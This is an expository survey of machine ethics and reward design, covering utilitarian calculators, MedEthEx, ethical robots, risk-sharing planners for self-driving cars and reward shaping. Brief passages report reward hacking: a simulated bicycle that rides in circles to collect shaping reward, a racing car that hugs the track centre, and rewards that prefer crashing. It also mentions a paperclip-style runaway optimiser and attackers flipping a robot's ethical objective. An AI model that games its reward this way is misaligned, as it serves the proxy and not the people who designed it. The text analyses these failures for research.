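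Complete mathematical precision doesn't remove this need. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wrote down a utilitarian sum for a simulated world made only of cells that change by fixed rules. The sum covers every pattern of cells that ever exists and every goal each pattern might have. Oesterheld still had to leave open how likely each pattern is to have each goal. The formula also doesn't settle whether to double one pattern's utilities, which is the same problem as whether to double Ben's.

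### Jeremy, a program for Bentham's arithmetic

Jeremy, named after Bentham, is one of the earliest programs of this kind. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gives its formula as

Total = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

with one product for each person affected. Suppose a carer uses it to decide whether to play two hours of dance music in the lounge. Ann loves the music, Ben quite likes it, and it may give Cal a three-hour headache. Intensity runs from −2 to 2 and duration is in hours.

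| Action | Person | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Ann | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| | Ben | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | Cal | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| | **Total** | | | | **1.2** |
| Quiet | Ann | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| | Ben | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | Cal | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | **Total** | | | | **0.6** |

Music has the higher total. If the carer puts the probability of the headache at 0.8 instead of 0.5, Cal's product falls to −4.8 and the total for music drops to −0.6, which is below the total for quiet.

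*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), by the program's creators, describes a simpler version. The user picks one of five descriptions for each person, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods, worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The user doesn't enter a duration, so a headache that lasts all night counts the same as one that lasts ten minutes.

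The menus also limit how bad a user can say anything is. If a user enters somebody's death as very displeasurable and very likely, it scores −1.6. Three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased score 2.4 in total, which outweighs the death. The user has to enter a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as "not very likely", which the program treats as 20%.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine can follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, because it does the arithmetic strictly, has no bias towards friends, and can evaluate every action on the list. That is fair, but the carer supplies the list, the people affected and all the estimates, so she can still favour her friends through what she enters.

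### From one sum to several duties

The team soon moved on from Jeremy because, as they point out, most ethicists think utilitarianism conflicts with moral intuition, since it would permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the team tried to learn one from examples.

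Their program MedEthEx advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on three duties, which are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program learned from four cases. The table gives the correct action's score minus the other action's score on each duty:

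| What the patient refuses, and why | Correct action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, for long-standing religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
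| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No weighted sum can give all four answers. If the weights are h, b and a, the antibiotic case requires 3a to be more than 4(h + b), so a must be larger than h + b, but the chemotherapy case requires a to be smaller than h + b. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as picking the action with the largest weighted sum of duties, but Anderson and colleagues expressly reject linear weights.

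The scoring scale is as much an obstacle as the addition. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.9 would fit all four cases. The team instead used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with the examples. The resulting rule is to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in life.

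Four examples were enough to produce a rule that settled the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. This is a neat result, but 18 cases is a very small domain. The right answers came from a book by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist, so the rule codifies their views. A nurse who uses the program also has to enter whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest moral question in the case.

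Other programs still add up harms and benefits but learn the weights. Goodall describes the Metric of Evil, a US Army-funded model that adds up the evil in each consequence of a battlefield action. Its developers adjust the weights until the totals match an expert panel's judgements. The model outputs a verdict without reasons, whereas MedEthEx has a rule that a nurse can read and disagree with.

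### A robot that simulates what happens next

Jeremy needs a person to predict the consequences of each action. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that predicts some of them itself. Its "consequence engine" simulates the robot and its surroundings and tests each possible action before the robot moves.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options. For each option, the engine rates the danger to the person and to the robot from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The last column, which is not part of their method, adds the two ratings.

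| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right, bumping into the person | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. If all its actions are equally safe for the person, it picks the one that is safest for itself. Choosing the action with the lowest sum instead would also send it ahead right here. The two methods would give different results if an action lowered the person's danger from 4 to 3 but wrecked the robot. The robot would take that action, even though the sum would rise from 8 to 13, because the person's safety has lexical priority.

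Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with two small wheeled robots, the second of which played the person. The software treated a square of floor 60 centimetres across as the hole. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds ahead. When the first robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When the "person" headed for the hole, the first robot left its route, got in the way and then carried on to its goal in every run.

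The results were much worse with two "people" heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. The simulation favoured neither person, and in the other 14 or so runs the robot tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. It did better when chance differences in timing made one person appear in danger first.

A person in the same position could pick someone at random and run. The robot recalculated every half second and had no rule for sticking with a choice. A designer could easily add one, for example by requiring a new plan to beat the current one by some margin. The five steps don't include such a rule because they handle each decision in isolation.

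In the Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield notes that a simulation can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. But the engine covers only the consequences that its programmers included. They set the danger ratings and entered the position of the hole, and the engine doesn't count a harm that takes eleven seconds to arrive. In the follow-up paper *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used formal verification, a mathematical check of software, to test whether the engine selects the option it should. This can catch a mistake in the selection, but it doesn't test whether the ratings are right.

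### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much a robot's behaviour depends on the line of code that defines the score. Two humanoid robots played a guessing game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was right. The other, the assistant, knew and could point at a button, go to one itself or do nothing. The assistant predicted where both robots would end up under each option, and gave each robot a higher score the further it would be from the wrong button.

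Let q_person and q_robot be those scores. The researchers then tried three definitions of the total:

- With q = q_person, the assistant pointed out the right button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.
- With q = q_robot, it went to the right button itself, and sometimes blocked the person's way.
- With q = −q_person, it steered the person away from the right button.

Nothing else in the program changed. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, similarly points out that a single typing error could reverse the priorities of a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

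Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of hackers or dishonest manufacturers changing such a line casts serious doubt on putting explicit ethics into driverless cars. This seems too strong, because any car that plans its route by minimising a cost function already has a penalty for collisions, and a hacker could reverse the sign of that penalty whether or not it is labelled as ethics. They reply that explicit ethics concentrates a car's behaviour in a few rules, which makes an attack easier. That is a good reason to protect those rules, but having only a few also makes them easier for an inspector to find and check.

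### Cars that people approve of and cars they would buy

Adding up harms and benefits can favor a self-driving car harming its own buyer. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents about cars that could sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians.

In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, of 451 people, approval of the sacrifice averaged only 23% when it would save a single pedestrian, and rose with the number saved. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found a similar pattern in behaviour. People driving a car in a simulation generally spared as many figures as they could.

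People were less willing to buy a self-sacrificing car than to approve of it. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it always protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them and a relative to save more pedestrians. In another survey, people rated the self-sacrificing car as highly moral and were happy for others to have it, but gave it fewer points as something to buy.

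This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a world of utilitarian cars but is tempted to own a protective one. Governments often solve such problems by making everybody follow the same rule, as with compulsory vaccination. But the people surveyed mostly opposed a law requiring utilitarian cars. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

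Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and programming them to minimise casualties would prevent ten more. If the law delays the cars by one year, saving ten extra lives a year would take a century to make up for the 1,000 deaths that the cars would have prevented.

These surveys are weak evidence of how people would spend real money. They took place in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in such a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change. They also described crashes in which every death was certain. Somebody who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software, so the dilemma may affect the taxi company more than the passenger. Manufacturers still face pressure to put passengers first, because they can advertise passenger safety to the people who pay, and pedestrians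 aren't their customers.

### Germany's rules for crashes

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission on the subject, which published its report, the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), in June of that year. According to The Next Web (2017), its 14 members included philosophers, theologians, traffic experts and company representatives, and they agreed on 20 rules. Several of them bear directly on what a car may add up:

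- Protecting human life always comes first, so the car should damage property before it injures anyone.
- In an unavoidable accident, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- The car may not offset victims against one another.
- Manufacturers may program cars in a way that generally reduces the number of people hurt.

A programmer can easily translate two of these rules. Putting people before property becomes a lexical priority, and the ban on considering personal features means leaving those features out of the function.

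The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce casualties. *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists both without explaining how they fit together. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview on the Technical University of Munich's website, a member of the commission addresses this by comparing the car with a hijacked plane. Germany's constitutional court has ruled that the state may not shoot down such a plane, even to save more people on the ground. The people on the plane are identifiable individuals, whereas general programming reduces casualties before anybody knows who the victims will be.

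There is a good argument for this distinction. If I'm as likely as anyone else to be in each position in a future crash, a rule that saves the larger group lowers my chance of dying, so I have reason to accept it in advance. The argument is weaker for someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car, because she isn't equally likely to be in each position. It is also harder to apply when the car calculates during the emergency, because by then its sensors have located two people on the left and one on the right, whereas the programmer didn't know who would be hurt.

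The commission also held that automated driving is called for if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. This standard adds up accidents across the whole population. Goodall reports that an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash for there to be 99% confidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than a human driver. He also cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a lower total might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died.

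### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) simulates a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The car brakes, predicts how badly each crash would injure people, counts everybody equally and steers towards the crash with the lower total injury. In one example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle and still hits it at 17.3 metres per second. Braking achieves little at that distance, so the decisions the car made a few seconds earlier matter more.

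Goodall mainly argues that a car makes ethical decisions all the time, because every manoeuvre distributes risk among road users. When a car crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room, the cyclist becomes safer and the oncoming driver less safe. No one can drive without imposing some risk on others. A passenger car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry needs eight, and nobody can predict what everyone nearby will do for that long.

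The trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one, is simpler than driving because it involves one decision and the result of each option is certain, while a car makes many small decisions with uncertain results. Treating the car's decisions as choices about risk makes the trolley problem a special case in which the result of each option has a probability close to 1.

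### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into working software. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed along it. At every time step, the planner does the following:

1. It generates many possible trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, it calculates the risk to every road user.
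3. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
4. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty, and the car follows the cheapest one.

The risk to a person is

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the planner calculates p from the overlap between their likely positions and the car's. As a trajectory lasts several seconds, the planner uses the highest value that p × H reaches along the way.

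The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes somebody's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × (speed of A relative to B)

where m is mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5. An S-shaped curve, fitted to US accident records, then converts the change into the probability of a serious injury. The curve has different settings for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age and gender, and the planner does not count damage to property.

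The maximum acceptable risk is a limit rather than a term in the sum. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. A limit of zero would prevent the car from moving, like the care robot that never leaves its charging bay, so the designer has to choose a positive number. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and picks the trajectory with the lowest risk cost.

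### The four terms of the risk cost

When a valid trajectory exists, the planner adds the costs of risk, discomfort and delay. The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The published equation prints J_B again in the last term, but the surrounding text makes it clear that J_R belongs there. Each term stands for a principle:

- **Bayes (J_B)** is the average risk to everyone involved. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the planner.
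- **Equality (J_E)** is the average difference in risk between two people, over all the possible pairs.
- **Maximin (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It comes from Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst off.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** reduces the weight on the risks of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of heavy vehicles also carry a little responsibility however well they drive.

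Take two paths and three people. On path A their risks are (0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and on path B they are (0, 0.05, 0).

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Bayes term | 0.0200 | 0.0167 |
| Equality term | 0 | 0.0333 |

The sum favours B, which puts all the risk on one person. The equality term favours A. If we ignore the other two terms, A becomes cheaper when

0.0200 w_B < 0.0167 w_B + 0.0333 w_E

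which means that w_E must be more than a tenth of w_B. If the limit on any one person's risk were 0.03, the planner would reject B before it calculated either cost.

Responsibility can change this threshold. Suppose the second person has walked into the road against a red light, so the planner counts only half of her risk. The Bayes term minus the responsibility term is then 0.0167 for A and 0.0083 for B, and the planner chooses A only if w_E is more than a quarter of w_B. This calculation divides the responsibility term by the number of people, as the Bayes term does, but the published formula omits that division. With three people, the formula as published would reward the car for endangering anyone whose responsibility exceeded one third. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their planner never seeks to do this, so the omission is probably another slip.

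If the equality term's weight is too high, the planner can choose a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. For example, if one path gives a passenger and a pedestrian risks of (0, 0.05), the Bayes and equality terms, weighted equally, add up to 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075. If another path has risks of (0.05, 0.05), the sum falls to 0.05 + 0 = 0.05, so the planner chooses that path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can prevent it by keeping w_E below half of w_B. In the example with three people, any w_E between a tenth and a half of w_B would make the car choose A and avoid this problem.

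The scale of the maximin term causes a different problem. Suppose the 0.02 on path A is a 4% chance of a harm of 0.5, while the 0.05 on path B is a 50% chance of a harm of 0.1. With all the weights equal and γ set to 1, the risk costs are 0.52 for A and 0.15 for B, which strongly favors B. The maximin term dominates the result because its harms aren't multiplied by their probabilities. With γ set to 10, the risk costs are about 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, which favors A. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, just as the weights for a trip to lunch were meaningless without the range of each attribute.

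### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Some risk shifted from them to the car, but their risk fell by more than the car's rose. If this holds on real roads, the conflict in the surveys may be milder than it appears, since passengers would give up little safety for a large benefit to others.

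The evidence for that is still thin:

- The researchers gave every principle the same weight, as an example. They do not recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk.
- They did not test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.
- The risk figures come from the same model that the planner minimises, so they can't reveal a mistake in that model.
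- The simulated accidents provide a separate check, but there were few of them. The total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

### Learning to drive within a risk limit

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner called EthicAR by trial and error on recordings of real traffic. The planner learns to maximize its reward for ordinary driving while keeping a separate total for ethical risk below a limit. The risk measure follows Geisslinger and colleagues in combining the probability of a collision with the harm it would cause.

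In symbols, the program looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

where J is the expected reward, D is the expected total risk and η is the limit. The number λ is the price of risk. During training, it rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is comfortably within it. The designer therefore chooses a limit and the procedure finds the weight. This is useful when people can say how much risk is acceptable more easily than they can say how many minutes a broken leg is worth.

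Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training procedure replays them more often than the rest. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods without driving worse. To predict where pedestrians and cyclists would go, the program used their actual recorded paths with some random error added. No car on the road has access to those paths, so the test was easier than real driving in an important way. The limit applies to an expected total, so unlike a limit on each person's risk, it doesn't by itself prevent the program from putting most of that total on a few people.

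### When the predictions are wrong

All of these programs depend on predictions, and small errors in them can reverse a decision. In the example with three people, path B's total is better by 0.01. If the real risk to the second person is 0.07 instead of 0.05, path A is better. A planner that compares hundreds of trajectories will also tend to choose ones whose risk it has underestimated, because the underestimate improves their totals.

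Goodall lists hardware faults, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning as possible causes of a crash. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner models uncertainty only about where other road users will go. If the camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner leaves her risk out of the sum. The delivery robot in Tallinn may likewise have failed to register the red light.

Exaggerating every risk also causes problems. Some drivers approach a queue at speed and turn into an empty lane at the last moment. Until they turn, this looks just like the start of a rear-end collision. Goodall points out that a car that took evasive action every time would be impractical and dangerous. A sensible compromise is to add a margin to each risk based on how uncertain it is, though somebody has to choose that number too. The margin would make the car slow down near a pedestrian it can't see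 clearly.

These problems aren't a reason to stop calculating, because a planner without a risk term still imposes risks on people, and in the simulations the standard planner imposed more. But the problems do mean a car shouldn't treat a difference of 0.01 as a moral reason unless its predictions are that accurate.

### People who lose by the sum

A person can object that a lower total does not help whoever bears the harm. Goodall gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. The rider wearing a helmet is less likely to suffer a serious brain injury, so a car programmed to minimise damage will hit him. If it had to hit one of two cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. People who have paid to protect themselves would therefore be more likely to be hit in such cases.

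Geisslinger and colleagues avoid these particular results by leaving helmets and safety ratings out of the harm model. This is probably the right choice, but if helmets do reduce injuries, a model that ignores them will sometimes pick the crash that does more harm.

The rest of their planner partly protects individuals. The equality term penalizes concentrating risk on one person, and the limit rules out trajectories that are too dangerous when there is a safer alternative. Neither is a right, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the equality term, and the planner can exceed the limit in an emergency. An absolute right not to be put at risk would prohibit all driving. A right not to face more than a certain risk for somebody else's convenience is more realistic, and the limit comes close to expressing it.

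Another worry about the responsibility term is that, as Geisslinger and colleagues admit, a car usually can't tell whether someone has run into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker. A high weight on responsibility would punish the person in either case, possibly with death, for what is normally a minor offence. This is a reason to keep the discount small until somebody has tested it.

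### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights should come from a social consensus and might differ between countries or even individuals. They describe user choice as an important requirement and plan to study what users prefer. The surveys suggest that, given a free choice, many car owners would approve of the fair setting but pick the protective one. Vanderelst and Winfield argue against adjustable ethics altogether, because an owner or a technician could move the settings outside the acceptable range, by mistake or on purpose.

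The case for letting users choose is strongest when the choice affects only them. An owner can reasonably decide how much comfort to give up for a faster trip, but she should not decide how much risk her car imposes on a cyclist, who has no say in the settings. A regulator could therefore fix the limit on risk to other people, along with the weights that distribute it, and leave the rest to the owner. Bonnefon and colleagues found that respondents disliked the idea of a law that might sacrifice them in a crash. The respondents might accept a rule about how much room a car must leave when it passes a bicycle, but the researchers did not ask about one.

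Governments already weigh harms against benefits. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit implicitly weighs safety against the flow of traffic. A self-driving car's planning software needs that trade-off as a number before the car can drive.

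## Writing a reward function for a machine that learns by trial and error

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner predicts where each path will lead before the car moves. A reinforcement learner usually starts without such predictions and has to learn from the rewards it gets. The designer therefore has to turn an aim into a series of small rewards, and some aims can't be divided that way.

### Paying for an aim in instalments

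Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what somebody's preferences must be like for this to be true.

If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of utility theory, some function u scores every history, which is a record of what the machine observed and did. A designer can then reward the machine after each step with the change in u, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, so calculating it requires remembering the whole history. Most designers instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

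A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A mean that t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for every A and B

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

In terms of utilities, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

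Adding the same first step to two continuations may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must shrink all such differences by the same proportion and can't reverse any of them.

Suppose t is a minute's wait at the kerb, A is a good delivery, B is a bad one, and γ(t) is 1. Each side of the first formula is then a coin toss between a good delivery and a bad one. The wait comes before the good delivery in one toss and before the bad delivery in the other. The company must be indifferent between the two tosses, because both give the same chances of a wait, a good delivery and a bad one.

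Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r represents them through

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is whatever follows t. The number γ is the discount. At 1, later rewards count in full, and at 0.99 each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a weaker condition, that people's preferences between futures don't depend on the past. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may be larger than 1, on everything after it. Even this condition fails for a care-home resident who likes variety and would rather go to whichever of the garden or lounge she didn't visit yesterday.

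### Aims that the latest step can't express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot knows only its position, no Markov reward scores the four policies that do this above all the others.

Some preferences about a whole trip can't be expressed by adding up separate rewards for each part. Suppose a pavement has two stretches, and pedestrians want a delivery robot to stay on one side for the whole trip but don't mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for taking the left and right sides of the first stretch, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards on the second. The designer needs L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ each to be larger than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two totals for staying on one side have the same sum as the two totals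 for crossing over, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂.

Giving the robot a little memory solves this problem. If its description of the situation, called the state, includes the side it used last, the reward function can penalize it for crossing over. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later resolved this type of counterexample by adding information to the state. However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so a designer has to choose the few facts that matter.

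Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take a fully known environment and a description of the acceptable behaviour, and either return a suitable reward or report that none exists. They tried one on random tasks, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike.

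Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having a single reward that works in both. This theorem matters more for a robot that will work on many streets, because testing a reward on one street doesn't guarantee that it expresses the same aim on the next.

Some aims can't be represented by a utility function, even with a perfect record of the past. Suppose a company wants the highest earnings per trip that keep the average number of near misses at or below one. A slow route earns 5 with no near misses, and a fast route earns 10 with two, so the company prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the trip is cancelled, whichever route the company picks. The slow route then earns an average of 2.5 with no near misses, and the fast route earns an average of 5 with an average of one near miss. Both are within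 the limit, so the company now prefers the fast route. This switch violates the independence axiom, so no utility function can represent the company's preferences. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can also violate the continuity axiom. EthicAR, the driving program that keeps its expected risk below a limit, has an aim of this form.

### Whether one number is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a different and bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. It suggests that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities would all arise in a machine that learned to maximise one simple reward well enough in a rich environment. Its example is a machine that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the machine might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting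 company.

The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that received no reward until the end of each game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, though nobody rewarded it for either. According to the paper, a single number can also represent weighted combinations of competing goals, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

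Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a machine should receive a separate reward for each objective. They give several reasons:

- A weighted sum can never select some balanced options, and no single number can represent some lexical priorities.
- Trade-offs change. If electricity doubles in price, a robot that has learned about time and energy separately can switch policies at once. A robot that has seen only the total has to learn again.
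- When something goes wrong, a machine with one reward can report only that its action had the highest expected total. With separate rewards, it can show what it gave up and for what.
- The pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to do so.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what would make a machine capable, but a machine rewarded for collecting pebbles could be highly capable and still be disastrous. They also argue that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If that is right, we can infer very little from a machine's competence about whether its reward represents anyone's values.

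Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums, but a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A term that depends on comfort and independence together can favour the balanced option, although giving that reward during an afternoon may require a running record of both so far. Separate rewards still require a choice of trade-off. In Vamplew and colleagues' proposal, the machine learns good policies for many possible trade-offs, and a utility function then selects one. People can review that choice after seeing how the machine behaves, and change it without retraining the machine. This seems to me the strongest practical argument for separate rewards, and it doesn't depend on the theory of intelligence.

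*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, recommends staying open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical formulas, but most of the driving research below used a single reward.

### Extra reward for progress

A reward can express the aim perfectly and still be useless for learning. A delivery robot that gets points only for reaching the customer's door moves at random at first, so nearly all its early attempts score zero.

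Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards on the way to its goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded the bicycle for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. If half of a circle 20 metres around brings the bicycle 6 metres closer, and each metre of progress earns one point, the bicycle earns 6 points per lap and can keep earning them without ever reaching the goal.

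The damage from reward shaping is often hard to see. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can make a machine learn faster while lowering the quality of the best behaviour it can reach. In one project they reviewed, researchers trained a car in a racing game and rewarded it for staying near the middle of the track. The car did so, even though the fastest line through a bend usually cuts across the track. Standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and leave the machine to find the method.

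### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't cause this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the machine moves from s to s′, it gets the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With no discounting (γ = 1), moving a metre closer to the goal adds a point and moving a metre farther away subtracts one, so riding in a full circle adds nothing.

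With discounting, the extra reward over three steps from s₀ to s₃ is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over any number of steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The first term also disappears if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a run can end. In a run that never ends, repeated discounting shrinks that term to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the machine started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

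The formula can reward a robot for standing still without making that the better choice. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still 100 metres from the door gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A robot that goes from the same spot to the door also collects exactly 100 in extra reward, but it gets the true reward for the delivery as well, so its total is higher.

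Forgetting to set the final potential to zero is a mistake. Suppose a run ends when the robot crashes, and the potential there is still minus the distance to the door. The leftover term makes a crash near the door score better than one far away, even though the distance might have nothing to do with how bad the crash was.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. None of these guarantees means that the original reward is right. If it leaves out pedestrians, shaping that preserves the best policy will help the robot learn to ignore them sooner.

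### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for a reward function and tried them on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | Question | In the driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does it reward methods without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
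| Order of preference | Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Indifference point | How much risk does it accept? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
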